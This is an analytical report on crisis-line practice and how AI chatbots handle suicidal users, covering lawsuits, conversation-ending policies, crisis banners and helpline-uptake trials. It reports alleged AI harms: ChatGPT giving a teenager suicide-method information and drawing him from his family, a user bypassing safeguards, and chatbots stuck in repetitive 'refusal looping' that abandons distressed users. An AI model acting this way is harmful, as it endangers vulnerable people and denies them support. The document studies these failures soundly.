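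Few crisis-line calls end in involuntary rescue. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) analysed nearly two million calls to centres that reported such data between 2019 and 2023. Counsellors classed about 3% of calls as imminent risk and sent emergency services in 2%. They did so without consent in about a quarter of the imminent-risk calls, or fewer than one call in a hundred overall. However, in a 2007 sample from four centres, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, so the outcome may depend partly on who answers.

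The possibility may also put off people who have never called. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that 988 would send the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report from Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line run by trans people, calls for an end to all interventions without consent. Even the network's policy, as Gould and colleagues describe it, treats involuntary rescue as potentially traumatic and likely to deter some people from seeking help again.

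Samaritans, which runs a helpline in the United Kingdom, gives callers more control. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* describes its volunteers' role as listening to callers respectfully, without judging or directing them. The volunteers do ask about suicide. Samaritans has traditionally let callers decide whether to call an ambulance, except for children and adults who can't make decisions for themselves. Some helplines fall between the two approaches. In *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, helpline staff said they informed emergency services if the person had shared their details, and kept supporting those who refused.

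The disagreement is partly about values. Sending a rescue without consent can save someone who would be grateful a day later, while promising callers that they will stay in control may persuade someone to ring who would otherwise tell nobody. The evidence doesn't yet show which effect is larger. Hoffberg and colleagues found only two randomised trials of crisis lines, and neither compared policies on consent.

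### Ending a contact

A crisis conversation normally ends by agreement. In 988's model, the counsellor first makes a connection and checks immediate safety, then listens and plans, and finally wraps up with an offer of follow-up. If an ambulance is on its way, the counsellor can stay on the line until it arrives, or check afterwards with the hospital, the emergency call centre or the person.

Crisis lines allow workers to end some contacts early, though not because the person is talking about suicide. Common grounds are sexual harassment, sustained abuse and hoax calls. Some lines also limit the length or number of calls from people who ring every day. The worker usually gives a warning first, checks that the person is safe, and leaves them free to ring again.

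When the line drops, the worker can ring back or send another message if the service has the person's number and its rules allow it. If the caller was at imminent risk, a US counsellor can also ask the local emergency call centre to help find them. Drapeau reports that in 8% of imminent-risk calls, emergency services went out but couldn't find the person.

Therapists have stricter duties because they have taken someone on as a client. Professional codes use the term abandonment for when a therapist stops treating someone who still needs care without arranging for it to continue. The American Counseling Association's code forbids abandonment. The American Psychological Association's code lets psychologists end therapy when the client no longer needs it, isn't benefiting or is being harmed by it, or when the client threatens them. Even then, they should normally prepare the client and suggest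 other providers. Neither code binds a volunteer on a single call or a software company, but both show that the profession considers an ending abandonment when it leaves the client unprepared and with nowhere else to go.

### How well it works

The best evidence about what happens during a call comes from a randomised trial of counsellor training, led by Gould and published in 2013. US crisis centres received a suicide intervention course at different times, so researchers could compare trained and untrained counsellors. Hoffberg and colleagues report that monitors listened to 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 74% higher with a trained counsellor, and the odds of seeming more hopeful were 35% higher. Trained counsellors were also more likely to explore reasons for living.

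Many callers are no less suicidal at the end of a call than at the start. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites a study by Mishara and colleagues in which suicidal urgency fell in 16% of callers, stayed the same in 76% and worsened in 8%. Nearly 16% of the 1,431 monitored calls fell below a minimum standard, for instance because the helper lacked empathy or respect, and in four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide. Comparisons between a chatbot and "a trained human" should therefore use measured human performance rather than what the manual prescribes.

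Callers are much more positive. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers, on average 13 days after their call. Almost 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. About 41% had had suicidal thoughts since the call. The study had no comparison group, and counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services to take part, so the people in most danger were missing. Callers who felt the call had failed them may also have been less willing to be interviewed.

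In the same interviews, callers who felt that the counsellor had listened, solved problems with them and understood their risk reported better results on all three measures, including fewer returning thoughts. Receiving a referral for mental health care made no significant difference to any of these measures. Callers who are feeling better may remember their counsellor more kindly, but that wouldn't explain why referrals showed so little effect.

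Many people do not follow up a referral. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 376 suicidal callers about two weeks after their call. Overall, 44% had followed up a referral. The rate was 68% for callers sent back to a therapist or service they already knew, but 14% for those sent to a new mental health service. Including people who found care elsewhere, 52% of those given a mental health referral received care. Among all callers who did not receive care, more than half said they thought the problem would pass or that they could handle it themselves, and 41% of the suicidal callers in that group cited cost or insurance.

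The risk also lasts well beyond the call. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 1,656 young people whom a Chinese hotline had rated as high risk, and 17% carried out a suicidal act within a year. This is why many services ring people back. Gould, Lake and colleagues' *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* drew on 550 callers at six centres. About 80% of those interviewed believed that the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, but this study also had no comparison group.

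Safety planning has stronger support. Psychiatric News (2018) reported on a study by Stanley, Brown and colleagues of 1,640 patients who had come to US veterans' emergency departments in a suicidal crisis but didn't need to be admitted. Staff at five hospitals made a safety plan with 1,186 patients and then telephoned them, 3.7 times on average according to NEJM Journal Watch. The other 454 received usual care at four other hospitals. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (2026) reports that over six months the first group was about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour and about twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health visit. Suicidal behaviour occurred in roughly 3% of the first group and 5% of the second.

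This was a cohort study, although some later papers call it a randomised trial. Nobody assigned the hospitals at random, so differences between them could explain part of the result. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the telephone calls. Other evidence also favours safety planning. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (2025) cites pooled results for adults in which safety planning reduced suicidal behaviour by 43%, with a plausible range of 20% to 59%. It also cites a trial that randomised by site across eight emergency departments, where more screening and safety planning reduced suicides and suicide-related visits by 43%.

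### What a chatbot can copy

A general-purpose assistant resembles a gatekeeper more than a clinician. It can ask the man directly whether he is thinking about suicide, listen to the answer, and help him reach someone. He has already spent an hour telling it about his father and his sister, and it could also help him write the first four parts of a safety plan in his own words. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside recommends that chatbots first find out whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go, and direct the person to human contact more firmly as distress rises. For someone in acute crisis, she would have the chatbot offer to help them through the next ten minutes while connecting them to 988.

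Crisis lines ask everyone about suicide, but a chatbot shouldn't adopt that rule unchanged. 988 Lifeline justifies it on the grounds that the person has contacted a suicide prevention service. About a quarter of the network's callers were suicidal in the years before the 2016 study, whereas OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A chatbot that asked everyone who wanted help with a CV about suicide would mostly be asking people who weren't in danger. It needs the monitor to detect a sign of risk first, and then it can follow the crisis lines' advice and ask within a few messages.

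Like a chatbot, telephone and text counsellors can't see the person they are helping, so this is less of an obstacle than it seems. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of text-based crisis support. In the largest, a survey of people who had used the US crisis chat, two-thirds of suicidal users found it helpful and 45% felt less suicidal by the end. A conversation by text alone can therefore be useful, at least when a trained person is replying. But typing hides slurred speech, crying and other people in the room, which a telephone counsellor can hear.

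Follow-up is harder for an assistant to copy. In the safety-planning study, a clinician who knew the veterans' plans telephoned them, but most chatbots wait for the user to come back. If the man closes the window, the assistant can't ring him, and it may not know whether he left in anger, fell asleep or is in danger. The service can also cut him off by accident. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn typed that she was suicidal and needed help into an early-2025 version of Claude. She had reached her usage limit, so she got a notice of when she could use that model again.

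The largest difference is in the last resorts available. A 988 counsellor who can't agree with the caller on anything safer can consult a supervisor and call an emergency service. An assistant often doesn't know where the user is, beyond perhaps the country, and it can't send anyone. Some companies have staff who could step in, but the assistant itself can only take steps that depend on the man's cooperation. In that respect it is closer to a Samaritans volunteer with an anonymous caller. If he won't say where he is or contact anyone, the assistant can still keep talking to him, as helpline staff do with people who refuse an ambulance.

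## Ending the conversation

A helpline volunteer stays with a caller who refuses other help. A company can instead program its chatbot to stop replying. How much the user loses depends on what the company closes, for example a single conversation or the whole account.

### What the user can still do

| Form | What the company does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One-turn refusal | Declines one request | Reply, rephrase or change the subject |
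| Locked thread | Stops all replies in one conversation | Usually open a new conversation at once |
| Session cap | Stops replies after a set time or number of messages | Come back when the limit resets |
| Account suspension | Closes every conversation on the account | Appeal, or go to another service |
| Withdrawal in stages | Removes a feature over days or weeks, with notice | Use it less each day and find something else |

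After a one-turn refusal, the man could write that he didn't mean it like that, and the assistant would reply.

Locking a conversation can discard the evidence that triggered the lock. The user can usually start a new conversation within seconds, but it won't include the hour he spent talking about his job, the mortgage and his father. If he now writes only that he is tired, the monitor has almost no evidence of risk, unless the company carries warning signs forward from earlier conversations, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries.

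A session cap ends a conversation regardless of its subject. Microsoft introduced one in February 2023, limiting its Bing chatbot to five turns per session because long chats had confused the model. A cap can also cut someone off during a crisis, as Hepburn found when she sent Claude a test message about being suicidal and hit its usage limit.

Account suspension is the most drastic of the five, because the user loses old conversations as well as the ability to start new ones. Companies use it mainly against misuse, but a person in distress can also trigger a misuse alarm.

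Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, lowered that limit over the following weeks, and steered them towards other features, such as making stories and videos. The company was already facing a lawsuit from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, as Fortune (2025) reported. The decision applied to a whole age group and did not depend on a tripwire. Teenagers who relied on a character had about four weeks to prepare, whereas a user whose thread is locked has no time to do so. But the final date was the same for everyone, including anyone in crisis that day.

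### The case for stopping

A hard stop guarantees that the model gives no more unsafe replies in that conversation, whereas a trained refusal can fail each time the user asks again. If the model gives an unsafe reply once in every thousand risky turns, someone who sends 100 risky messages has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). At one failure in a hundred, the chance is 63%. These figures assume that failures are independent and equally likely throughout, which probably understates the risk, given that OpenAI acknowledges its safeguards can weaken in long chats.

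Sometimes the conversation itself is the danger. An assistant that keeps asking a manic user interested questions may strengthen a delusion, and the user may need the chat to end so they can sleep. Continuing has no obvious value if the assistant keeps making things worse and the company can't correct its behavior.

Companies also have a practical reason to prefer hard stops. Engineers can specify one in a line of code, test it, and prove later that it worked. It is much harder to prove that a long, sympathetic conversation was safe.

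### The Raine lawsuit

A California court may have to decide whether OpenAI should have stopped such conversations. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC also allege that Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, that 67% of his conversations included mental health themes, and that ChatGPT drew him away from his family. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%, but that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

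If those figures are right, a lock at every score above 50% would have cut Adam off 181 times, and a lock at every score above 90% would have cut him off 23 times. Either rule would have taken effect long before he died. But the lawyers also allege that the system gave the last image he uploaded, on the day of his death, a score of 0% for self-harm risk. If so, a lock based on that score alone would not have been triggered, but one that took account of months of flagged messages could have been.

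Edelson PC argue that OpenAI could have ended these chats, noting that ChatGPT already blocks requests for copyrighted text. In their examples, ChatGPT only refuses a single request. It declines to supply the full text of a book in one and to make an image in the other, where it also invites the user to ask for something else. These refusals are good evidence that OpenAI could block particular content, but weaker evidence that it had a working way to end a chat and chose not to use it when users discussed suicide.

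The family want the court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up, and notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. Their lawyers write that any reasonable system would have suggested that Adam seek help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. A company that adopted only the last step would leave a teenager alone without telling anyone. Ending every conversation in which the subject came up would also cut off a novelist writing about suicide or a woman worried about her sibling.

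In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. If that count is right, it could help either side, because the trained safeguard worked many times, but OpenAI also let ChatGPT keep repeating the same kind of advice without trying anything else.

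The company also disputes that ChatGPT is a product, describing it as a "software based service" (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Under strict product liability, a maker can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. If the court accepts that ChatGPT is a service, the families could not claim strict product liability and would have to rely on claims such as negligence.

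The Raines' case is still pending. In January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that it be coordinated with other California lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order also paused the cases until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That article describes a lawsuit in which a father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his 15-year-old son expressed suicidal thoughts in March 2026, almost a year after Adam's death.

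### OpenAI's rules since 2022

The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI once had a safer rule and abandoned it. They quote guidelines, in force from July 2022, that required ChatGPT to answer requests for inappropriate content with a refusal such as "I can't answer that." The guidelines' self-harm category covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.

On 8 May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. When users talked about suicide or self-harm, the model was now supposed to give them space to feel heard, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". It was also supposed to avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm. Edelson PC calls these instructions an "unresolvable contradiction" and alleges that OpenAI's motive was to keep users engaged.

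The two rules are easier to reconcile than the lawyers suggest, because the first covers requests for harmful content and the second covers people who talk about their own distress. A model can refuse to give dangerous information and still keep talking, as crisis counsellors do. The lawyers themselves allege that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources. OpenAI also says it began training its models in supportive language and referrals in early 2023, more than a year before the alleged switch. Even the 2022 rule, as quoted, required the model to refuse a request but did not require it to end the conversation.

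More worryingly, the lawyers allege that the same document instructed ChatGPT to assume good intentions and forbade it to ask users what they intended. A model following that rule couldn't ask the question a crisis worker asks first. But OpenAI had also listed "ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the model's default behaviours, so the family may struggle to prove this allegation.

According to the complaint, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its category of disallowed content in February 2025 and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". It still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI extended that rule to delusions and mania in October 2025, and in December it added principles for users under 18 that put their safety ahead of other goals. In both later revisions, OpenAI told the model to respond supportively and encourage people to seek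 help offline, but did not tell it to end the conversation.

If the family's account is accurate, ChatGPT followed the instruction to stay in the conversation and broke the instruction not to enable self-harm. OpenAI could have prevented this by making the replies safe or by stopping them. Stopping them is much easier to build, but its drawbacks fall on users.

### What it is like to be cut off

Ni and Yang propose a mechanism for abrupt refusal secondary harm that begins well before the safety monitor fires. Someone confides in a chatbot, receives warm and attentive replies, and starts to feel safe. Then a safety rule takes effect and the chatbot replies with a stock sentence. Because the user can't see the rule, it looks to them as if a trusted listener has pulled away after hearing the worst, and they may feel ashamed, confused or abandoned. They may then trust chatbots less, avoid asking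 people for help, and be in more danger than before.

Ni and Yang draw on attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers and later extended to adult relationships. On this theory, a sudden withdrawal should hurt most if the person has a history of rejection, trauma or depression. Ni and Yang also draw on research into "ruptures" in psychotherapy, which are breaks in the bond between therapist and client that can stall treatment unless the two repair them. A clinician who restricts a patient in a crisis can explain why and remain involved, but after a hard stop nobody is there to do either.

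All of this is plausible, but Ni and Yang's paper is conceptual, and they tested none of it. They accept that a chatbot and its user don't have a therapeutic relationship, because the two lack shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability. Their main illustration is one anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote, whose writer described "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. They also count scripted disclaimers as abrupt refusals, including some that may leave the text box open, so their argument is about the sudden change at least as much as the lock. They propose a staged protocol instead, which they call a design hypothesis.

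*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States about refusals, of whom 32 used language models for mental health support and 21 worked in mental health. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. Participants read scenarios of refusals and rated their psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with a midpoint of 4. The average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals.

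Individual ratings varied widely around those averages, with standard deviations of 1.92 for users and 1.70 for professionals on a seven-point scale. Participants expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49), so some may have thought that a refusal could hurt at first and help later. The researchers took the scenarios from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the ratings are milder than one would expect if refusals were plainly harmful. However, the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

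Tang and colleagues then interviewed 16 people, six users and ten professionals, and divided the experience of a refusal into five phases:

1. Users form expectations before anything goes wrong. One had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, partly from newspaper articles, and was furious when it wouldn't discuss something.
2. The system decides that a message is risky, sometimes wrongly. A man who remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older received a refusal to give medical advice.
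3. The user reads the refusal. One woman felt shame when the chatbot told her that she had brought up something inappropriate.
4. The system recommends other help. Some users found this useful in retrospect, but others found it patronising or had no access to what it suggested.
5. The user decides what to do next. Some accepted the refusal, and one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

The interviews suggest that a gentler refusal is not always better. The woman who had felt ashamed preferred blunt refusals because she could at least recognise them, whereas she felt that soft ones hid the same stock language inside what looked like an ordinary reply. She also proposed a "listening mode", in which users could keep writing but the AI would no longer answer in its usual voice. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, despite the risk of seeming to abandon them, because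 they considered the model's replies too unpredictable in a crisis. One said that merely giving a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

Tang and colleagues counted any failure to engage with a request as a refusal, including a change of subject, so their ratings don't measure how people would react to a locked thread, which takes away more than a refusal does. In one of their interviews, a therapist described clients who became upset when she had to act on their suicidal intent, and who said they would tell her nothing in future. She could hope to repair the relationship over the following sessions, but an assistant can't do that in a locked thread, and the user may learn only which words to avoid. If the man writes more guardedly next time, the monitor will be less likely to flag him.

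Locking the conversation also prevents the assistant from finding out whether the alarm was correct, and most alarms are probably false. If the person is in danger, the company can no longer tell whether the danger is growing, and the person might turn to a service with weaker safeguards.

### Why Claude can end abusive chats

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. It intended this for rare, extreme cases in which a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude has repeatedly tried to redirect them. Claude can also end a chat if the user asks.

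Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 end conversations mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. The company is uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but in tests before release, Opus 4 showed a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content and tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic considered an exit a precaution with little downside. The user also loses little, because although they can't send new messages in the closed thread, they can immediately open another or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

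Anthropic told Claude not to end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, and linked the restriction to user wellbeing. When Claude ends a conversation with an abusive user, it has already tried the alternatives, and the user loses little beyond a target for the abuse. But a person at risk may lose the only conversation they are willing to have, and ending it does nothing to reduce the danger they are in.

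The exception is also broad, because the word "might" means that Claude doesn't have to be sure. It makes sense for Claude to require less evidence to stay than to leave, because wrongly suspecting a risk means putting up with an abusive user for longer, while wrongly dismissing one means leaving someone who may be about to act.

Some people are both abusive and at risk. A frightened or drunk man may insult the assistant in the same message where he says he can't go on. A crisis worker might end the call after checking that he was safe, but under Anthropic's rule Claude should keep talking with him. It can do this without accepting the abuse or granting any harmful request.

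### When a hard stop is defensible

A company shouldn't end a conversation just because someone has expressed suicidal thoughts. The alarm may well be false, and if it is correct, the person needs contact with someone. No study has compared people whose chats a company locked with similar people whose chats continued, so the size of the harm from locking is unknown. The assistant can refuse dangerous requests without closing the conversation, which gives most of the protection of a lock without cutting the person off.

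The case for stopping is much stronger when the assistant's own replies are the danger and the company can't make them safe in time. The assistant might keep confirming a delusion, or keep returning to a role-play in which a character encourages self-harm. The company should then end the role-play or replace the model, and lock the thread only if that fails. Even then it should close as little as possible, because locking one thread and letting the user start a safe new conversation does far less damage than suspending the account.

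Persistent abuse can also justify ending the conversation, provided there is no sign of risk. The assistant can also stop after a handoff, once a human has answered and the person no longer needs the assistant. A session cap is reasonable if the user knows about it in advance, but the software should let a conversation about suicide run past the limit. If a company withdraws a feature, it should give notice, as Character.AI did, and arrange support for people who are in crisis when the feature ends.

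Whenever a conversation is locked, the user should be told why, without being accused of wrongdoing. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed liked how the companion chatbot Replika apologised that it was still learning to talk about a topic. The assistant should give a warning a turn or two earlier to make the ending less sudden, unless the next reply is likely to be dangerous. The crisis contacts should stay on the screen and keep working after the text box is greyed out.

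The user should also be able to read and copy the locked conversation. If the man had spent the last ten minutes writing a safety plan with the assistant, the thread would contain his sister's number and the steps he had chosen for a bad night. The company could hide any dangerous passages and leave the plan visible.

He also needs a way to continue if the lock was a mistake. An appeal form won't help him much at four in the morning unless someone is awake to read it. A new conversation, already open in limited mode with a short note on what triggered the monitor, would let him immediately explain what he meant.

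## Showing a scripted message

A scripted fallback lets a company show crisis contacts without locking the text box. Several US states now require companion chatbots to show such a message, but their developers still have to decide how to build it, and they should want to know whether anyone uses the number it gives.

### The parts of a banner

The threshold for triggering a scripted message can be low because a false alarm does little harm. Writers draft the message, clinicians or a crisis organisation check it, and translators adapt it. The software then inserts the text unchanged, and the language model has no part in composing it.

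The software also has to work out which country the user is in, usually from the IP address or account settings, and pick a service from a helpline directory. Somebody has to keep that directory up to date, because helplines close, change their hours or add text services. A person who finally calls a number and finds it disconnected may not try another.

A banner can replace the assistant's reply or appear beside it. If it replaces the reply, the man who lost his job gets no answer to what he wrote, but he can't get a bad answer on that turn either. If it appears beside the reply, he gets both, but the banner doesn't correct a harmful reply. Either kind can include a button that starts a call or opens a text chat, so he doesn't have to copy out a number.

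### Anthropic's banner for Claude

Suppose the man is using Claude in Anthropic's own app. The classifier flags his sentence, and a banner appears beside Claude's reply. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner comes from a separate detection system, not Claude. Anthropic uses his location to choose from ThroughLine's directory, which covers more than 170 countries. He might see the 988 Lifeline in the United States or Canada, or Life Link in Japan. The directory lists several services for most places, so he can try another if the first keeps him waiting.

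Anthropic writes that it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does, which amounts to choosing a low threshold. The man can dismiss the banner, and neither using nor ignoring it affects his account.

After the man sees the banner, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. The pause helps the novelist, who might otherwise trigger the banner with every page, but it is riskier for the man. If he dismisses the banner at ten o'clock and writes something far more alarming at half past, he won't see a second one, although Claude can still mention a helpline in its reply. A developer could keep the pause for further alarms at the same level but show the banner again if the score is much higher.

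Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that builds free, anonymous mental health tools. The plan takes about five minutes, needs no account, and is available in nine languages. It leads the user step by step through much the same list as a clinician's safety plan. The man could fill it in while he waits for a helpline to answer. Anthropic suggests making the plan when the user feels steadier, and directs anyone in crisis to a helpline or the emergency services.

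Most of the evidence for safety plans comes from studies in which clinicians wrote them with patients, and in the veterans' study staff also phoned the patients afterwards. An online form is unlikely to reveal that a patient would never call the sister he listed. Allan, Khazem and colleagues tested a chat version of a similar plan in *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning*, but with only 51 adolescents, the trial was too small to show whether the plan prevents suicide attempts.

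Neither Koko nor the helpline sees anything he told Claude. This protects his privacy and may make him more willing to tap the button, but he has to explain the job, the mortgage and his father again.

Anthropic's published protocol lacks detail on the points that matter most to an outside reviewer. It gives no threshold or error rate, and it doesn't describe what the software does when a user dismisses the banner and keeps sending similar messages. The detection system runs in Anthropic's consumer app, so a company that builds its own chatbot on Claude can't assume its users will see the banner.

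### What a fixed text is good for

A user can sometimes make a language model less cautious by calling a request fiction or repeating it. Neither changes a banner's wording, because no model writes it. The user can still avoid triggering the banner, as the Ash user did by writing in a private code.

A fixed message is also easy to audit. Clinicians can read every word before anyone in distress sees it, which is impossible with replies that a model writes during the conversation. The company can log when the banner appeared, its version and the country it was for, and an inspector can check the log against the rules.

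A banner also still works when the model's training has less effect in a long conversation, or when the model stops offering a referral that the user has declined. The model can also respond when the monitor fails. Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources in most of the cases that its monitor had missed. A product is safest with both a banner and a model trained to respond to risk, provided that the monitor and the model don't fail on the same sentences.

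### Wrong numbers, repetition and tone

Software that detects a user's country will sometimes get it wrong. The user may be travelling or using a virtual private network, so someone in Lyon could be shown 988, the US crisis line, which won't help them there. Even when the country is right, someone who emigrated recently may want another country's helpline so they can talk in their first language. The banner should therefore show which country was assumed and let the user change it. A directory can also offer the wrong kind of help. Koko's own app adjusted its list to the problem as well as the country, so an American who reported an eating disorder saw an eating disorders association.

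Repetition makes a message easier to ignore. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, warn that people get used to static messages, especially when they are very distressed. If the message replaces the assistant's reply, repeating it can also stop the conversation.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, observed such halts in simulated conversations. For each of 298 scenarios from an existing dataset of ethically sensitive conversations, a language model played a user with a personality drawn from the scenario. Each simulated user talked to each of five chatbots twice, once with the user's emotions rising in stages and once without, for a total of 2,980 conversations. One recurring failure was "refusal looping". In their example, a user shrugs off an offence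 against a shop because the shop has insurance, and the chatbot answers that it can't encourage illegal behaviour. When the user objects that nobody gets hurt, the chatbot repeats the same sentence.

Deng and colleagues call the result an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or gives up while the chatbot keeps the same approach. Rising emotion made breakdowns more common. The share of conversations with at least one breakdown rose from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 91% for a small Llama 3 model.

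Those percentages cover seven kinds of breakdown, so they don't show how often the chatbots looped. The scenarios were mostly about wrongdoing, not suicide, the simulated users had instructions to escalate, and all five models are now old. An AI judge labelled the breakdowns, though human coders accepted 92% of its labels in a sample of 100. The study is weak evidence about how a suicidal person would react, but a scripted message that replaces the reply can loop in the same way. If the man answers "that's not what I meant" and sets off the tripwire again, he gets the same card.

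Deng and colleagues recommend "repair rather than termination", which means following a safety message with a response to the person, such as acknowledging what they said or suggesting a possible next step. The model can do this when the banner appears beside its reply. A banner that replaces the reply could at least have different approved texts for the second and third alarms.

The impersonal tone is harder to fix, because a text that clinicians approved in advance can't mention the mortgage or the father. Warmer wording may not help, since one user Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred blunt refusals to soft ones. A banner that is clearly a notice, shown next to a reply about his own situation, seems less likely to hurt than a stock text that imitates concern.

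### Whether people use the number

Most people who seek help in a crisis don't contact a hotline. According to *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, 17.5% of those who had sought help contacted 988, while 53.2% went to a health care provider and 39.8% to family or friends. MDedge reported on a survey of 118 young adults in Oregon who had suicidal thoughts and money worries. Those who had never texted a crisis line gave reasons such as embarrassment and doubt that it would work.

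Benchmarks can show whether a model gives a referral, but not whether anyone follows it. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023) that little research had yet examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms show them automatically.

The most encouraging result comes from Koko, which in 2017 was still a for-profit company that ran an anonymous peer-support app. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, tested whether a short automated exchange about people's reasons for not calling would lead more of them to seek help. The app randomly assigned every new user to one of two versions. Over six weeks, a classifier flagged 1,580 of these users as possibly in crisis, with human moderators stepping in when it was unsure.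 About a third of those flagged replied that they weren't in crisis themselves, because the flag was a mistake or they had written about someone else, but the researchers kept them in the trial.

Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. For the 805 people in the control group, that was all. The bot asked the 775 people in the other group how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". It showed the rest a menu of common reasons for not calling, with a few sentences of reassurance about each. They could choose more than one:

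- 53% just wanted to chat.
- 43% didn't want anyone to call the police.
- 31% felt that their thoughts were too intense.
- 20% didn't trust professionals.
- 14% had no phone.

For example, a user who was afraid of the police could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

The app sent a follow-up survey five hours later, and 652 people (41.3%) answered. Among respondents, 48.9% of those offered the exchange reported trying at least one of the services, compared with 39.8% of the control group, or one extra person for every 11 offered it. If we count everyone who didn't answer as not having tried any, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23.

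Both figures are self-reported, and one of the researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko. Among people who had called the alarm a mistake and later answered the survey, 40.7% still reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had denied a real crisis. The survey asked whether people had tried any of the resources, so some may also have answered yes after only opening a link. Over-reporting would inflate the totals, but it would explain the gap between the groups only if one group did it more than the other.

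The Dutch national helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention, measured clicks instead. Its website has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% of those who take it score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had not said they were very likely to get in touch. They asked everyone the main reason for this. The 610 people in the intervention group then got a message about that reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help. The 612 in the control group got the site's usual general advice.

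The tailored message did not lead more people to click through to the helpline. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The message did make people slightly more likely to say they would contact the helpline later, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more satisfied with the self-test.

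The trial was large enough to detect an effect like Koko's. In its protocol, Van der Burgt and colleagues (2023) planned for the same gap, 49% against 39%, and calculated that they needed 775 people. The result makes such a large improvement in clicks unlikely. Koko's exchange raised the odds of reported use by about 45%, while the Dutch data are compatible with at most an 18% rise in the odds of a click.

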